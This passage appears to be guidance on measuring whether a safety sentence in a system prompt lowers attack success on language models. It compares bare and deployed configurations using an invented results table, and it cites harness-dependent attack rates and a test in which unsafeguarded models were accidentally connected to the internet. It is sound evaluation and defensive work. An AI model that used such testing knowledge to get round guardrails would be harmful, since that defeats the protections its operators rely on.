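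A team that uses a hosted model can save the model name and stop reason from each reply, alternate between the arms, and repeat a pair of identical arms at the end. It should also make a narrower claim, for example that the sentence lowered attack success on this service, with the provider's protections in place, on certain dates.

Few companies deploy a model with an empty system message and no guardrail, so a large effect in that setting may not matter to them. The same objection applies to testing Llama 2 without its default prompt. *HarnessSafe* shows that the surrounding software can matter a lot, since attacks on GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded in 4% of cases in Codex CLI and 17% in Claude Code. Batalis makes a similar point about laboratory work, where a drug that slows the growth of two lung cancer cell lines may not work on others.

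The reply is to test both the bare and the deployed configuration, each with and without the safety sentence. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Configuration | Attack success without the sentence | With the sentence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare: empty system message, no guardrail | 60% | 35% | −25 points |
| Deployed: company prompt and guardrail | 12% | 8% | −4 points |

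Both effects can be correct. Deleting the sentence from the company's current product would raise attack success by 4 points. The sentence could matter much more if the guardrail also failed and let every request through, and the bare result suggests how much. The company would overestimate what the sentence does in its product if it saw only the first row. If it saw only the second, it might remove the sentence as nearly useless and then lack its protection if the guardrail failed.

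Running a model without safeguards carries its own risk. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests ran without the safeguards that come with its released models, which it describes as standard practice for such tests. The models were therefore less restricted than usual when a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. Before removing protections from an agent that can act on other systems, a team should try to reach an outside address from the test machine to check that it is isolated.

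When each arm requires training a model, a team may be able to train only one pair. The deployed pair is the better choice for deciding whether to remove a safeguard from a product. A paper that claims to show what the safeguard does by itself needs the bare pair.
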